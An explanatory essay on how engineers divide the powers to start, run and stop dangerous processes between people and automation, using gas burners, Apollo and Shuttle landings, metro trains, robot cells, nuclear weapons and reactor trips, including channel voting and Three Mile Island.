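# Human authority over starting safety-critical processes that AI systems control

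## Starting, running and stopping as separate powers

Automatic equipment runs boilers, chemical reactors, power stations and many other processes that can kill people when they go wrong. In many of these plants, the equipment does nearly all the work, but nothing dangerous begins until a person orders it to. Initiation authority is the power to give that order. It is separate from the power to run the process afterwards and the power to stop it. Engineers divided the powers this way when they still wrote every rule that a controller followed. Developers now also build controllers that learn their rules through training. It is an open question how much initiation authority is worth when nobody can read the strategy of the controller that takes over.

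We can make that question precise using the example of an industrial gas burner. The danger is that unburned gas can collect in the furnace and explode when something lights it.

### A burner from start to trip

*Fuel Firing Apparatus* (Doran, 1994), an article for boiler inspectors, describes how a gas-fired boiler starts and runs. When the operator presses start, a fan blows air through the combustion chamber before any gas flows. This purge changes the air at least four times to clear leftover gas that a flame could ignite. Meanwhile, one switch confirms that air is moving and another that the gas pressure is high enough. The controls then open a small valve and light a pilot flame. Once a flame scanner detects the pilot, the controls open the two main shut-off valves and give the main burner a short, fixed time to light. From then on, a motorised valve adjusts the gas to hold the boiler's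 pressure or temperature and moves the air damper along with it, which Doran compares to a car's cruise control.

If the scanner stops detecting the flame, both main valves close, within one second on larger burners. This is a trip, an automatic action that takes a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. A vent between the two valves opens at the same time, so that gas leaking past the first valve escapes to the open air instead of entering the furnace.

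The airflow and the gas pressure are permissives, conditions that something must prove true before a start command can take effect. Switching the fan on doesn't prove there is airflow, because its belt may have snapped, so a separate switch has to detect the moving air. Under UFGS, the guide specifications for US government construction, the burner control accepts the operator's command and carries it out "if the required permissives are met". An interlock is the device or logic that blocks an action while such a condition is unmet. People in the trade use these words loosely, and the committee behind the US boiler code NFPA 85 has tried to define them precisely. NFPA (2017), the record of one round of its changes, includes a revision made to match new definitions of interlock, permissive and trip.

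### Four powers, and who holds them

Control of the burner involves four separate powers. Starting it means giving the start command, and permitting the start means deciding whether conditions are good enough for that command to take effect. Running the burner means setting gas and air from minute to minute, and stopping it means closing the fuel valves. In the sequence above, a person starts the burner, the automation permits the start and runs the burner, and either can stop it.

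The US Coast Guard's rule for ships' boilers, eCFR's *Oil-fired main boilers*, sets out nearly the same arrangement. After the crew has lined up the system and started the auxiliaries, a fully automatic boiler may require the operator to initiate only the purge, the lighting of further burners after the first, normal shutdown, a manual safety trip, and changes to the main set-points. The automation must do everything in between. It has to prove an airflow of at least a quarter of the full-load flow before the purge counts as begun, purge for at least 15 seconds and five changes of air, and stop the ignition attempt if a burner has not lit within 15 seconds.

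Other plants divide the powers differently. NFPA (2018), a later batch of committee text for the same code, provides for three types of burner management: automatic recycling, automatic nonrecycling and manual supervised. The fire is equally dangerous in all three, but a person's role in starting it differs. A recycling system relights the burner by itself whenever the steam pressure drops. A nonrecycling system runs the same automatic sequence, but a person must order each start. In a manual supervised system, a person works through the steps and interlocks check their order.

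The power to permit a start can also move between person and machine, and it can move in the opposite direction from the power to start. Under a UFGS specification for smaller boilers, the boiler may cycle on and off automatically, but after a flame failure a person must reset it by hand to permit automatic cycling again. Doran explains that a similar lock-out on the gas-pressure switches prompts the operator to find out what went wrong with the pressure, because the burner will not restart.

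The power to stop equipment has to stay independent of the power to run it, no matter who or what is running it. *Control of power boilers*, an article in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, says the interlocks must shut the equipment down whether the main control is in automatic or manual. The Coast Guard's list of trip conditions includes loss of the boiler's control power, so the fuel valves shut even if the controller loses power. Inspectors also test the shutdown function separately. The eCFR's *Required tests and checks* requires them to cause flame and ignition failures deliberately and verify the shutdown times. In Doran's version of the test, a technician closes a hand valve so that no gas can reach the main burner, lets the start sequence run, and watches the safety valves close when no flame appears.

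The term "automatic boiler" is therefore rather uninformative, because it can describe both a boiler that starts on a person's command and one that starts without human involvement.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the ten levels

Much of the writing on automation concerns a person's role in a single action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines three modes of control for critical infrastructure, in line with common usage. In a human-in-the-loop design, the machine acts only after a person approves the action. In a human-on-the-loop design, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. Under full automation, people have no routine role, but the machine still works within limits they set beforehand. The paper adds a fourth mode, human-in-command, in which people set goals and limits without intervening in individual actions.

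The older and finer scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Later writers condensed its ten levels into the short form below. The right-hand column applies each level to starting a burner and gives the result if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
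|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No start |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No start |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No start |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No start |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | No start |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The burner starts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The burner has already started |
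| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The burner has already started |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | The burner has already started |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The burner has already started |

Level 5 is the plainest human-in-the-loop design. Level 6 counts as human-on-the-loop, and so does level 7 if the person can still interrupt the action after it starts. From level 8 upwards, the person may never hear of the action, which is hard to call supervision. The loop terms match the scale only loosely, because they depend on whether a person can intervene, while the top levels differ in whether the person is told.

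At both level 5 and level 6, the computer proposes a start and a person can refuse it. But if the operator has left the room, the process starts at level 6 but not at level 5.

The burner's start button is hard to place on this scale. In the condensed version, level 1 has the person doing everything, which is wrong for a machine that purges, ignites and regulates by itself. The 1978 wording fits pressing start better. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) notes that the lowest levels in the 1978 wording describe a person who does the whole job up to the point where the computer takes over to carry out the decision.

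Sheridan later helped to divide the single scale by function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and dismisses the one-dimensional scale as "mind-limiting", because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues for designs that score high on both. The burner is a modest example, since its ignition sequence is fully automatic but runs only when a person wants it to.

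*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that people and machines control together, defines each level of automation by the set of actions available to the automation. This plain definition may be the most useful one for assigning powers. Under it, keeping initiation authority with a person means removing one action from the machine's set and leaving the rest.

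### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulators for blurring control and oversight. Drawing on the literature on company boards, they define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. An operator who can watch a flame through a sight glass but cannot reach the fuel valve has oversight, and a stop button would give her some control. In their usage, control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people reasons to do better next time.

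They concede that the boundary depends on how one draws the system. A production line with a human inspector at its end can count as an automatic line that somebody oversees, or as one larger system with a person inside its controls. Either way, as they observe, oversight can prevent harm only if it ends in some act of control. The operator at the sight glass may be the first to see the flame go out, but the furnace will still fill with gas unless she, or someone she can call in time, can shut the valve.

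A human-on-the-loop design is meant to give a person control, but that control can shrink to oversight without any change to the equipment. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid gives three conditions for a real override: the person needs enough time, enough knowledge (ideally from sources other than the machine itself) and enough practised skill. Without enough time, the stop button is still there but no longer useful. The job itself is another obstacle. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the operators of automated plants as having very high responsibility and very little to do.

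Being in the loop does not guarantee control either. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, and they regard this as a veneer over an automated process. The person at level 5 holds the start command, but knowing the level is not enough to tell whether that person exercises any judgement.

### Commands that add hazard and commands that remove it

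The ten levels don't account for what a command does to the process, which is a serious gap. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting an action, which is level 4. This is sensible for lighting a burner, but after a flame failure the controller would only recommend closing the fuel valve while unburned gas poured into the furnace. Because the FAA couples risk with uncertainty, and a lost flame is usually not very uncertain, a careful reader could still let the controller close the valve automatically under this rule. Sorting commands by whether they start or stop the process gives the same answer more simply.

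A command adds hazard if the process can do more harm once the command takes effect than it could before, and removes hazard if the process can do less. Lighting a burner adds hazard, and closing its fuel valve removes it. If an operator hesitates over a start, or is out of the room, the plant goes without steam for a while. If a trip has to wait for the same operator, the delay is dangerous. The Coast Guard's rule allows four seconds between the automatic detection of an unsafe condition and the closing of the fuel valves, which is too little time to ask an operator for approval. Requiring human approval is therefore a safeguard for commands that add hazard but a defect for commands that remove it.

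The distinction between starting and stopping only partly matches the distinction between adding and removing hazard. Starting an emergency cooling pump removes hazard, for example, and switching off the pump that cools a hot reactor adds it. For infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen fully automate the split-second balancing that keeps an electrical failure from spreading, but require a person's approval to restore service after an outage. Both actions are protective in a broad sense, but re-energising a damaged network can hurt someone because it puts power back into equipment that may be faulty. Sharma and Pursiainen use speed and the consequences of error as their criteria, which gives much the same allocation as asking whether an action adds or removes hazard.

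Some commands fit no single category because they lower one hazard and raise another, for different people. A breaker that disconnects a faulty cable removes the risk of fire along that cable, but if the cable feeds a hospital whose backup generators fail to start, the same action cuts off the ventilators. Studying the breaker alone cannot settle which hazard matters more. McDermid makes a related distinction between systems that can safely be switched off and systems that must keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A stock exchange can suspend trading in a share automatically, whereas a driverless car may need some tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. Stopping the car or the ship is a task that the machine has to perform well, and cutting the power halfway through is the wrong way to do it.

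Whether purging the burner's furnace with air adds or removes hazard depends on what is in the furnace at the time. Purging before ignition is the safest step in the sequence, and the Coast Guard's rule also requires an automatic purge after every normal shutdown. After a safety trip, however, the rule forbids any automatic increase in airflow and leaves the purge under manual control. A furnace that has just lost its flame may hold a mixture with too much fuel to burn, and extra air can dilute it until it can explode.

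## Why engineers kept the start command with people

On boilers with automatic recycling systems, designers let a pressure switch give the start command. On many other machines, they automated nearly everything except the start, which they left to a person. Five reasons for this recur. Some actions are irreversible once they begin. A person may notice something that the sensors miss. A start can usually wait while somebody thinks it over. A fault is less likely to start a process that also needs a human command. If the start goes badly, the person who gave the command can answer for the decision. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and all five rarely apply to the same machine.

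### Apollo: consent five seconds before ignition

In July 1969 a computer flew Apollo 11's lunar module through the engine burn that began its descent to the Moon. Don Eyles, who helped program it, describes the sequence in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004). After the crew keyed in the landing program, the computer worked out when to light the engine and which way the spacecraft should point at ignition, and counted down. With seven and a half seconds left, it fired small thrusters to settle the propellant in the tanks. At five seconds the display flashed to prompt the crew for a "go", and Buzz Aldrin keyed PROCEED. The engine lit at 10% throttle, and 26 seconds later the computer raised the throttle to maximum.

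If Aldrin had done nothing, the engine would have stayed off. The ignition software set one flag when the ignition time arrived and another when the crew consented, and it lit the engine only after both were set. If the crew consented late, the engine lit as soon as they did. The crew also had to arm the engine with a switch. Mission rules set a maximum delay for each burn, which planners had worked out beforehand.

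Five seconds is too short a time to reconsider a Moon landing. The crew and the controllers in Houston had deliberated earlier, and the crew used the keystroke to confirm that no new problem had come up since.

The computer also needed approval from the crew and the ground before it could use the landing radar's readings to update its estimate of the lander's altitude, even though its software checked those readings for plausibility. Aldrin displayed the difference between the radar's altitude and the computer's, which was about 2,900 feet and within the expected error. Houston approved, and Aldrin entered the command that let the computer use the readings for navigation.

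The same engine had started without anyone's consent on an earlier flight, Apollo 5, an uncrewed test in Earth orbit in January 1968. The computer lit the descent engine on time but shut it down a few seconds later because a monitoring routine wrongly detected an engine failure. Shortly before the flight, engineers had decided to delay arming the engine because they suspected a leaky valve. The delay meant that the propellant had further to travel, so thrust built up more slowly than the routine allowed for. Changing the waiting time would have been easy, Eyles writes, "but nobody told us". The automatic start had worked, and the error was the protective shutdown. An astronaut who knew about the valve might have let the engine run, but correcting the waiting time would also have prevented the shutdown.

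### The Shuttle's landing gear

NASA's Space Shuttle glided back from orbit, and its computers could fly the approach. *Space Shuttle autoland design*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes an automatic landing system that took over at 10,000 feet and guided the orbiter to main-gear touchdown. The system's designers kept the flight path close to what a pilot would fly, so that a pilot could take over more safely. In practice, pilots always took over. NASA (2005) explained in a public question session that computers flew the first part of the return and the commander took over about midway.

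The computers could not lower the Space Shuttle's landing gear. The commander or the pilot had to give the command. Hydraulics then released the hooks that held the gear up, and it fell free, according to NASA's *Shuttle Flight Operations Manual* (1978). To prevent accidental deployment, a valve that cut off hydraulic pressure stayed closed during the mission. The valve that extended the gear also received no power until the commander or the pilot gave the command.

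The usual explanation for this arrangement is that the crew could not raise the gear again in flight. The gear doors formed part of the heat shield, so if the gear had dropped in orbit or early in the descent, the orbiter would probably have burned up. If it had dropped later but still too soon, the extra drag would have shortened the glide, and the orbiter had no engine power to make up the distance. Because the computers were not connected to the gear, no software error could cause either accident.

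However, leaving the landing gear command to the Shuttle's pilots meant that the orbiter would land on its belly if they did nothing, whereas an Apollo crew that did nothing stayed in orbit. Pilots lowered the gear at around 300 feet, some seconds before touchdown. By requiring a pilot to give the command, the designers protected against the hazard of the gear coming down too high, but they relied on that pilot to lower it before landing.

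After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA made plans for a crew to shelter in the International Space Station if their orbiter was too badly damaged to bring them home. NASA would then have to land the empty orbiter or abandon it. In the summer of 2006 it announced a solution, which the Kiko's House blog post *Space Saturday II* (2006) describes as a 28-foot braided cable. The cable would let ground controllers activate systems that crews had previously switched on themselves, including the power units, the landing gear and the drag chute. *Space Shuttle Gains Remote-Control Landing Capability*, a Slashdot post by rufey, adds that it would connect an avionics bay on the middle deck with the flight-deck controls.

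The cable would have moved the command from people in the cockpit to people in Houston. It also suited an empty orbiter, where lowering the gear too early could no longer kill a crew but having no way to lower it would wreck the vehicle.

### Pressing start on a train

Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* places many older metro lines at the industry's grade of automation 2, where the driver closes the doors and initiates the departure, and the train then accelerates and brakes by itself. London's Victoria line has worked this way since it opened in 1968. The operator presses two start buttons together, so that pressing one by accident cannot start the train.

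The European Railway Agency's handbook for mainline drivers, *Automatic Driving (AD)*, gives the fullest account of such a start. After a station stop, the automation holds the train on its brake. An engage button appears on the driver's display once several conditions are met, including that the doors are closed and locked, the stopping time has expired, and the signalling permits the whole train to clear the platform. The driver must then check that it is safe to go, for instance that passengers have finished getting on and off and that nothing is in the way. The train stays at the platform until the driver presses the button.

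Once the train is moving, the automation does not respond to the driver's traction lever, so the driver has to leave automatic driving to speed up. Any brake command from the driver overrides the automation and disengages it.

If the train stops somewhere other than a scheduled stopping point, perhaps because the line ahead is occupied, the automation holds it only until the signalling allows it to move, and the handbook does not require anyone to press the button again. The train is as heavy and as fast as it was at the station, but fewer people are likely to be standing beside it. A human start is required at the station, where the automation has the least information about what is next to the train.

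### Why a reset must not restart the machine

Industrial robots often work inside a fence whose gate has an interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens. Suppose a technician walks in to free a jammed part and the gate swings shut behind her. The interlock correctly signals that the gate is closed. If the controller resumed work on that signal alone, the robot would start with her beside it.

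ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, separates the reset from the start. After an interlock has stopped a robot, the stop stays in force until somebody presses a reset device on purpose. The device must be outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view of it. Pressing it must not set anything moving. It only lets the control system accept a start command again, which somebody must give separately.

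A large cell may have no single spot from which a person can see every corner. Designers can then require a person to press one button deep inside the cell and another outside it within a short time, so that the reset works only for somebody who has just walked through.

Other industries separate resetting from starting less strictly. On the smaller UFGS boilers, for example, the next ignition after a manual reset may need no further command. For trains, the European Railway Agency makes the restart depend on why automatic driving was interrupted. If the driver brakes, automatic driving stays off until the driver engages it again. If one of the automation's own operating conditions lapses, the system may not command traction, but automatic driving resumes by itself if the condition returns within five seconds. A driver who brakes may have seen a hazard, such as a person on the track, and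 a brief loss of data is no reason to suspect one.

### "Always" and "never"

Nuclear weapons engineers summarize the underlying trade-off with the words "always" and "never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and it must never detonate otherwise. Each lock that engineers add makes a detonation without a proper order less likely, but the lock could also fail and stop the weapon from working when a genuine order arrives.

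In the United States, the president gives the order to use nuclear weapons. Military crews confirm that the order is authentic, enter a code if the weapon has a coded lock, and launch or release the weapon, which then runs its own sequence. Modern American designs place switches called strong links between the power source and the detonators. One type closes only when it receives a long, specific pattern of pulses that represents human intent. Stray current from a fire or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to reproduce that pattern. Another type closes only after sensing motion like that of a real flight. If nobody sends the pattern, power cannot reach the detonators.

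Since 1968, the American safety requirement has limited the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signal. That chance must be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

Requiring a human command can keep an accident from starting a dangerous process. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The break-up pulled on one bomb much as a deliberate release would have, so its parachute opened and it went through much of its arming sequence. It did not explode because a switch that the crew operated from the cockpit was still set to safe. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that only this simple, low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

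Organisations do not always give preventing unauthorised starts as much weight as their engineers do. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that the US Air Force had for years set the unlocking code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the hardware still required a code, but the code did not protect against an unauthorised launch.

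### How well the reasons hold up

Irreversibility explains why people kept the commands for the Shuttle's gear and the bomb, but not the command for the train, which can brake again soon after it sets off. A bad departure can still do irreversible harm by injuring a passenger whose coat is caught in a door, but nearly every hazardous start can lead to an injury. Irreversibility therefore affects how much care a start needs, but it isn't a reason to have a person make the decision. People also make slips. Before Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong had said he did not plan to use his hand controller to shift the landing site the computer chose. Eyles reports that Armstrong apparently did so once by accident, late in the approach.

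The argument that people hold the start command because they can see what sensors cannot is stronger, partly because it can be tested. If it is right, we would expect designers to take the command away from people once the equipment can detect enough, or once there is nothing left to see. This is roughly what happens with machines. Safety standards allow some small machines to start when the operator closes the guard, with no separate button, provided that neither a person nor a hand could remain inside. On the railways, Paris converted Line 1 of its metro to driverless running in 2011 and 2012, after fitting doors along the platform edges. Vancouver's SkyTrain has carried passengers without drivers since the 1980s and mostly relies on detectors that stop trains if something falls onto the track.

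A person can supply facts the computer lacks only if they have a separate way to observe them. During the preparations for Apollo 11's descent, the computer reported that the landing radar's antenna was in the wrong position. The crew could see that the relevant switches were set correctly, but they cycled them anyway and the warning cleared. The switch for a different radar, which the crew did not need for landing, caused much more trouble. *Landing Apollo via Cambridge* (Eyles, 1989) explains that this switch was in a position that used up part of the computer's time. The checklist had told the astronauts to put it there. Neither Aldrin nor Houston knew of the problem when Aldrin keyed PROCEED. It overloaded the computer about five minutes later, and a hardware specialist thought of the cause only that evening. Aldrin's consent could not protect against an error in the instructions that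 he and everyone else were following.

The argument that people have time to decide also holds in most of the cases. A late start reduces a factory's output somewhat or makes a metro less punctual, and Apollo's planners had quantified the delay they could accept. The argument fails for the Shuttle's gear, because the pilots had only seconds, and it is weak for a president who learns that missiles are already in flight. Even people who have time to deliberate may not do so. A metro driver who presses start at every station all day probably does not deliberate each time, and how often approvers notice errors has to be measured.

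The most robust reason is protection against unintended activation, which depends least on anyone's judgement. The Goldsboro switch worked because the accident resembled a bomb release but did not operate the switch as a crew member would have, not because anyone decided against detonation. Aldrin's keystroke gave similar protection because a timing error in the computer could not have supplied it. The protection comes from requiring a signal that the rest of the system is unlikely to produce, and it disappears if something else can send the same signal. Connecting the Shuttle's cable would have created a second way to command the landing gear, which is a good reason to connect it only when the crew was leaving.

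Another reason to keep the start command with a person is so that someone answers for the decision, which concerns the institution around the machine. The European Railway Agency divides responsibility at the moment the driver presses engage. The driver is responsible for checking that it is safe to start, but once the train is in automatic mode, the driver "is not responsible for train movements". This division is fair if the driver can see the platform and has time to look. It is much less fair to a driver with neither the view nor the time, because pressing engage then mostly determines who is blamed.

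During the Apollo 11 landing, the person who had to answer for the decision to continue was well prepared to make it. After the first overload alarm, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, had to say whether the landing should go on. He had recently helped review the computer's alarms, and the reviewers had judged this one acceptable unless it came too often or the spacecraft left its path. Two specialists supported him, and his "go" reached the crew about half a minute after the alarm.

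The need to hold someone accountable does not by itself justify a start button on each train. When a driverless train leaves a station, the operating company and the engineers who approved the system can be held accountable. They made their decision months or years earlier, with more time and better evidence than a driver has at the platform.

### Buran, and the pull of custom

On 15 November 1988 the Soviet Union launched its shuttle, Buran, from Baikonur with nobody aboard. It orbited the Earth twice, came back through a strong crosswind and landed itself on a runway near the launch site. Buran's designers had automated the flight but left the decision to launch with people. In late October, the automatic countdown had halted less than a minute before lift-off because a piece of ground equipment was slow to retract, and the launch team then chose a new date.

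Buran showed that 1980s technology could lower a spaceplane's landing gear without a person. But it flew to space only once, which makes it poor evidence about reliability, since one success is compatible with quite a high failure rate. Gear that dropped too early would have destroyed an expensive but empty spacecraft, whereas on the Shuttle it would also have killed up to seven people.

However, the rule that kept a hazardous command with the Shuttle's crew also put people at risk. Because the orbiter could not land without pilots, John Young and Robert Crippen had to be aboard the untested vehicle for its first flight to orbit, in April 1981. Engineers knew less about that flight than about any later one. The Soviet engineers could make their first attempt with no one aboard.

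Preference seems to have played some part in the American choice. NASA never used its automatic guidance all the way to landing. The crew left it engaged for part of the approach on the second flight. Years later, when NASA was planning longer missions, engineers were still discussing whether to test it fully and whether to automate the remaining steps so that an orbiter could return without the crew's help. The cable of 2006 suggests that making the missing connection had never been technically difficult. Many of the early astronauts had been test pilots and were probably not eager to become passengers, but status need not have been their only concern. They would have been aboard if the gear dropped at the wrong time, and leaving the computers unconnected was an easy and very effective way to prevent that.

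The same mixture appears in the most famous case of a pilot taking over, Armstrong's moon landing. All six Apollo commanders who landed on the moon flew the last stretch partly by hand, which looks like a professional habit. But Armstrong could see that the automatic landing would bring him down among very large rocks just short of a large crater, and the computer had no instrument to detect the rocks. He took control of the spacecraft's attitude and flew past them while the computer continued to manage the engine's thrust.

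The interests are easier to see on metros. SkyriseCities' *Automatic Train Operation*, a post on a Toronto forum, calls running trains without a driver or attendant controversial, although it says that systems in Europe and Vancouver have demonstrated its safety. Drivers and their unions want to protect jobs and operators want to save on wages, so neither side's safety argument is disinterested. It is more useful to ask what the start button still does on a particular line. Europe's Rail, the European rail research partnership, lists checking that the track ahead is clear among a driver's tasks at grade 2. On a line with open platforms and no means of detecting a person on the track, that check is an engineering reason to have the driver start the train. If the operator installs platform doors and track detectors, keeping the button should require another justification.

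## Why protective actions start without a person

Engineers automated protective actions mainly because these actions, unlike most starts, can't wait for an operator. Requiring a person's consent would also be the wrong kind of safeguard, because it can only prevent an action, and the main danger is that the action doesn't happen.

Nuclear engineers made the division between operation and protection unusually explicit. Operators bring a reactor to power in stages, over hours, but the emergency shutdown equipment acts without them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes the system that runs a reactor from the systems that shut it down and start emergency equipment.

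One of the NRC's guidelines applies both policies to a single valve, which sits between a reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit and a connected system built for lower pressure. The NRC recommends an interlock that keeps the valve from opening while the pressure is too high for the weaker pipes, and automatic closure if the pressure rises past that point. The valve therefore needs a command and a safe reading to open, but closes on a dangerous reading alone. The guideline makes an exception where the connected system supplies emergency cooling, presumably because a valve that stayed shut there could keep water from the core.

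### A reactor trip, step by step

In many pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear reactor, four sensors measure the same quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Each sensor has its own channel, with separate wiring and a separate power supply, and the channel changes its output when the reading crosses a fixed limit. When at least two of the four readings are past the limit, logic circuits cut the voltage that holds two circuit breakers closed. The breakers are in series on the line that powers the grips holding the control rods, so either breaker alone can cut the power. The grips then release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight and absorb neutrons, stopping the chain reaction within a few seconds.

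Engineers design the chain so that losing electricity causes a trip. A channel without power counts as a vote to trip, and a blackout drops the rods. When the NRC reviews a trip system, it examines everything from the sensors to the devices that carry out the trip, including the power sources and any bypasses.

After the rods drop, the reactor still needs water to cool it, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. Other automatic signals therefore start emergency pumps. An electric pump cannot start when its power is cut, so plants have several pumps and back them up with generators.

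Once a protective action has begun, it has to finish. A 1971 engineering standard, which the NRC quotes, defines a protective function as everything from sensing a condition to "the initiation and completion of the protective action". If the pressure falls back below the limit a second after the breakers open, the rods still go in and stay in. Without this rule, a reading that wavered around the limit could switch an emergency pump on and off repeatedly. The standard also requires an operator to act deliberately before the plant returns to operation, like the manual reset on a robot cell. Operators find the cause, close the breakers and withdraw the rods in stages, which amounts to an ordinary start.

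### No credit for the first minutes

Before a reactor gets a licence, its designers calculate how it would behave in a list of accidents, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. They assume that the operators do nothing useful for an initial period, during which the plant must still remain safe. In Germany this period has long been thirty minutes, and in American analyses it has often been ten. Designers of some newer reactors, in which gravity supplies the cooling water, aim for three days.

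The analysts expect operators to need time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out, usually with many alarms sounding. In a handbook of human reliability that the NRC published in 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated the chance that a control-room crew would fail to diagnose an abnormal event at 100% after one minute, 10% after ten minutes, 1% after twenty and 0.1% after thirty. These estimates rested heavily on expert judgement, but if they are even roughly right, a crew needs about twenty minutes to become as reliable as an automatic channel that fails once in a hundred demands.

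### The arithmetic of "both" and "either"

A channel can miss a real emergency. It can also act when there is none, which engineers call spurious actuation. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing when it should act and a 1% chance of acting when it should not, and that channels fail independently. The system's error rates then depend on how many channels must agree before it acts.

| Channels that must agree | Acts wrongly | Fails to act |
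|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

If each channel independently has a 1% chance of signalling wrongly and a 1% chance of missing an emergency, requiring two channels to agree cuts the chance of a wrong action to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But the system then misses an emergency if either channel misses it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Accepting a signal from either channel reverses the two figures. When two of three channels must agree, the chance of either kind of error is about 0.03%, because two channels must err together and there are three possible pairs. These schemes are routine enough that a GE Vernova safety document for a British reactor assessment abbreviates them as 2oo2, 2oo3 and 2oo4.

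The best arrangement depends on which error does more harm. If a missed start does 1 unit of harm and a wrong start does 1,000, requiring both channels to agree gives an expected harm of 0.0001 × 1,000 plus about 0.02 × 1, or about 0.12. Letting either channel start the process gives about 20, more than 150 times as much. For a trip, a miss does the greater harm, and with the two values reversed, letting either channel act is better by the same factor.

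The gas burner gets both advantages by having its two main valves one behind the other on the same pipe, so gas flows only if both open and stops if either closes. The Apollo lander's engine also ignited only if both of its ignition flags were set.

Large plants rarely let a single channel trip them, however, because an unnecessary reactor trip loses a day or more of electricity production and puts a sudden demand on the cooling equipment. There are also far more opportunities for a wrong trip than for a missed one, since a reactor may need to trip only about once a year, while a faulty sensor can send a false signal at any hour. Engineers therefore prefer a vote among several channels. With four channels, technicians can take one out of service for testing and the remaining three still provide a two-out-of-three vote.

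### When the channels share a fault

The table's figures hold only if channels fail independently. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a technician making the same wrong adjustment to each. The chance of this shared failure is 0.1%. In the either-of-two arrangement, missed actions rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%. In the two-out-of-four arrangement, they rise from 0.0004% to about 0.1%, roughly 250 times as many. Adding a fifth or sixth channel would hardly help, since the shared failure now causes nearly all the misses.

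NRC's *Issue 75* describes how both trip breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February. The relays that should have released them had worn excessively because of improper maintenance. If the breakers had failed independently, each once in a hundred demands, the chance of both failing on a given demand would have been one in 10,000, and the chance of this happening twice in a row would have been one in 100 million.

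Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. That is good evidence for keeping a manual trip, although it worked partly because the manual switch also powered a second coil on each breaker, which the automatic signal did not reach. The NRC later had plants of this design connect the automatic signal to the second coil as well.

Engineers usually guard against shared faults with diversity, which means doing the same job with a different kind of equipment. A federal regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires pressurised-water reactors to have equipment that differs from the trip system and starts the emergency feedwater pumps automatically if the trip fails. The NRC (2025) has proposed adopting a newer edition of its standard for safety systems. The proposed wording would require designers to address any common cause that could defeat a safety function, but not to follow the rest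 of the standard's clause on the subject.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water did not cover the core for long periods, and much of the core was badly damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

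The operators had reasons for their actions. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. As the NRC explains, no instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a separate tank that regulates the pressure. That level was high, and they worried about filling the tank completely. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour behind.

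The operators first cut the flow within about five minutes, well within the period when analysts assume that operators will do nothing to help. That assumption allows for operators who fail to act, but does not protect against interference. The rule that protective actions must go to completion did not help either, because the system had started the pumps as designed before the operators took them over.

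In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant had also interfered with emergency cooling when a relief valve stuck open and the pressuriser level rose, so it would be unfair to blame just one bad crew. The Davis-Besse incident did no serious harm because the reactor was at 9% power and the crew closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

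People also ended the leak at Three Mile Island by closing a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes. This fits the usual assumption that operators are unreliable in the first minutes of an accident and much more useful later.

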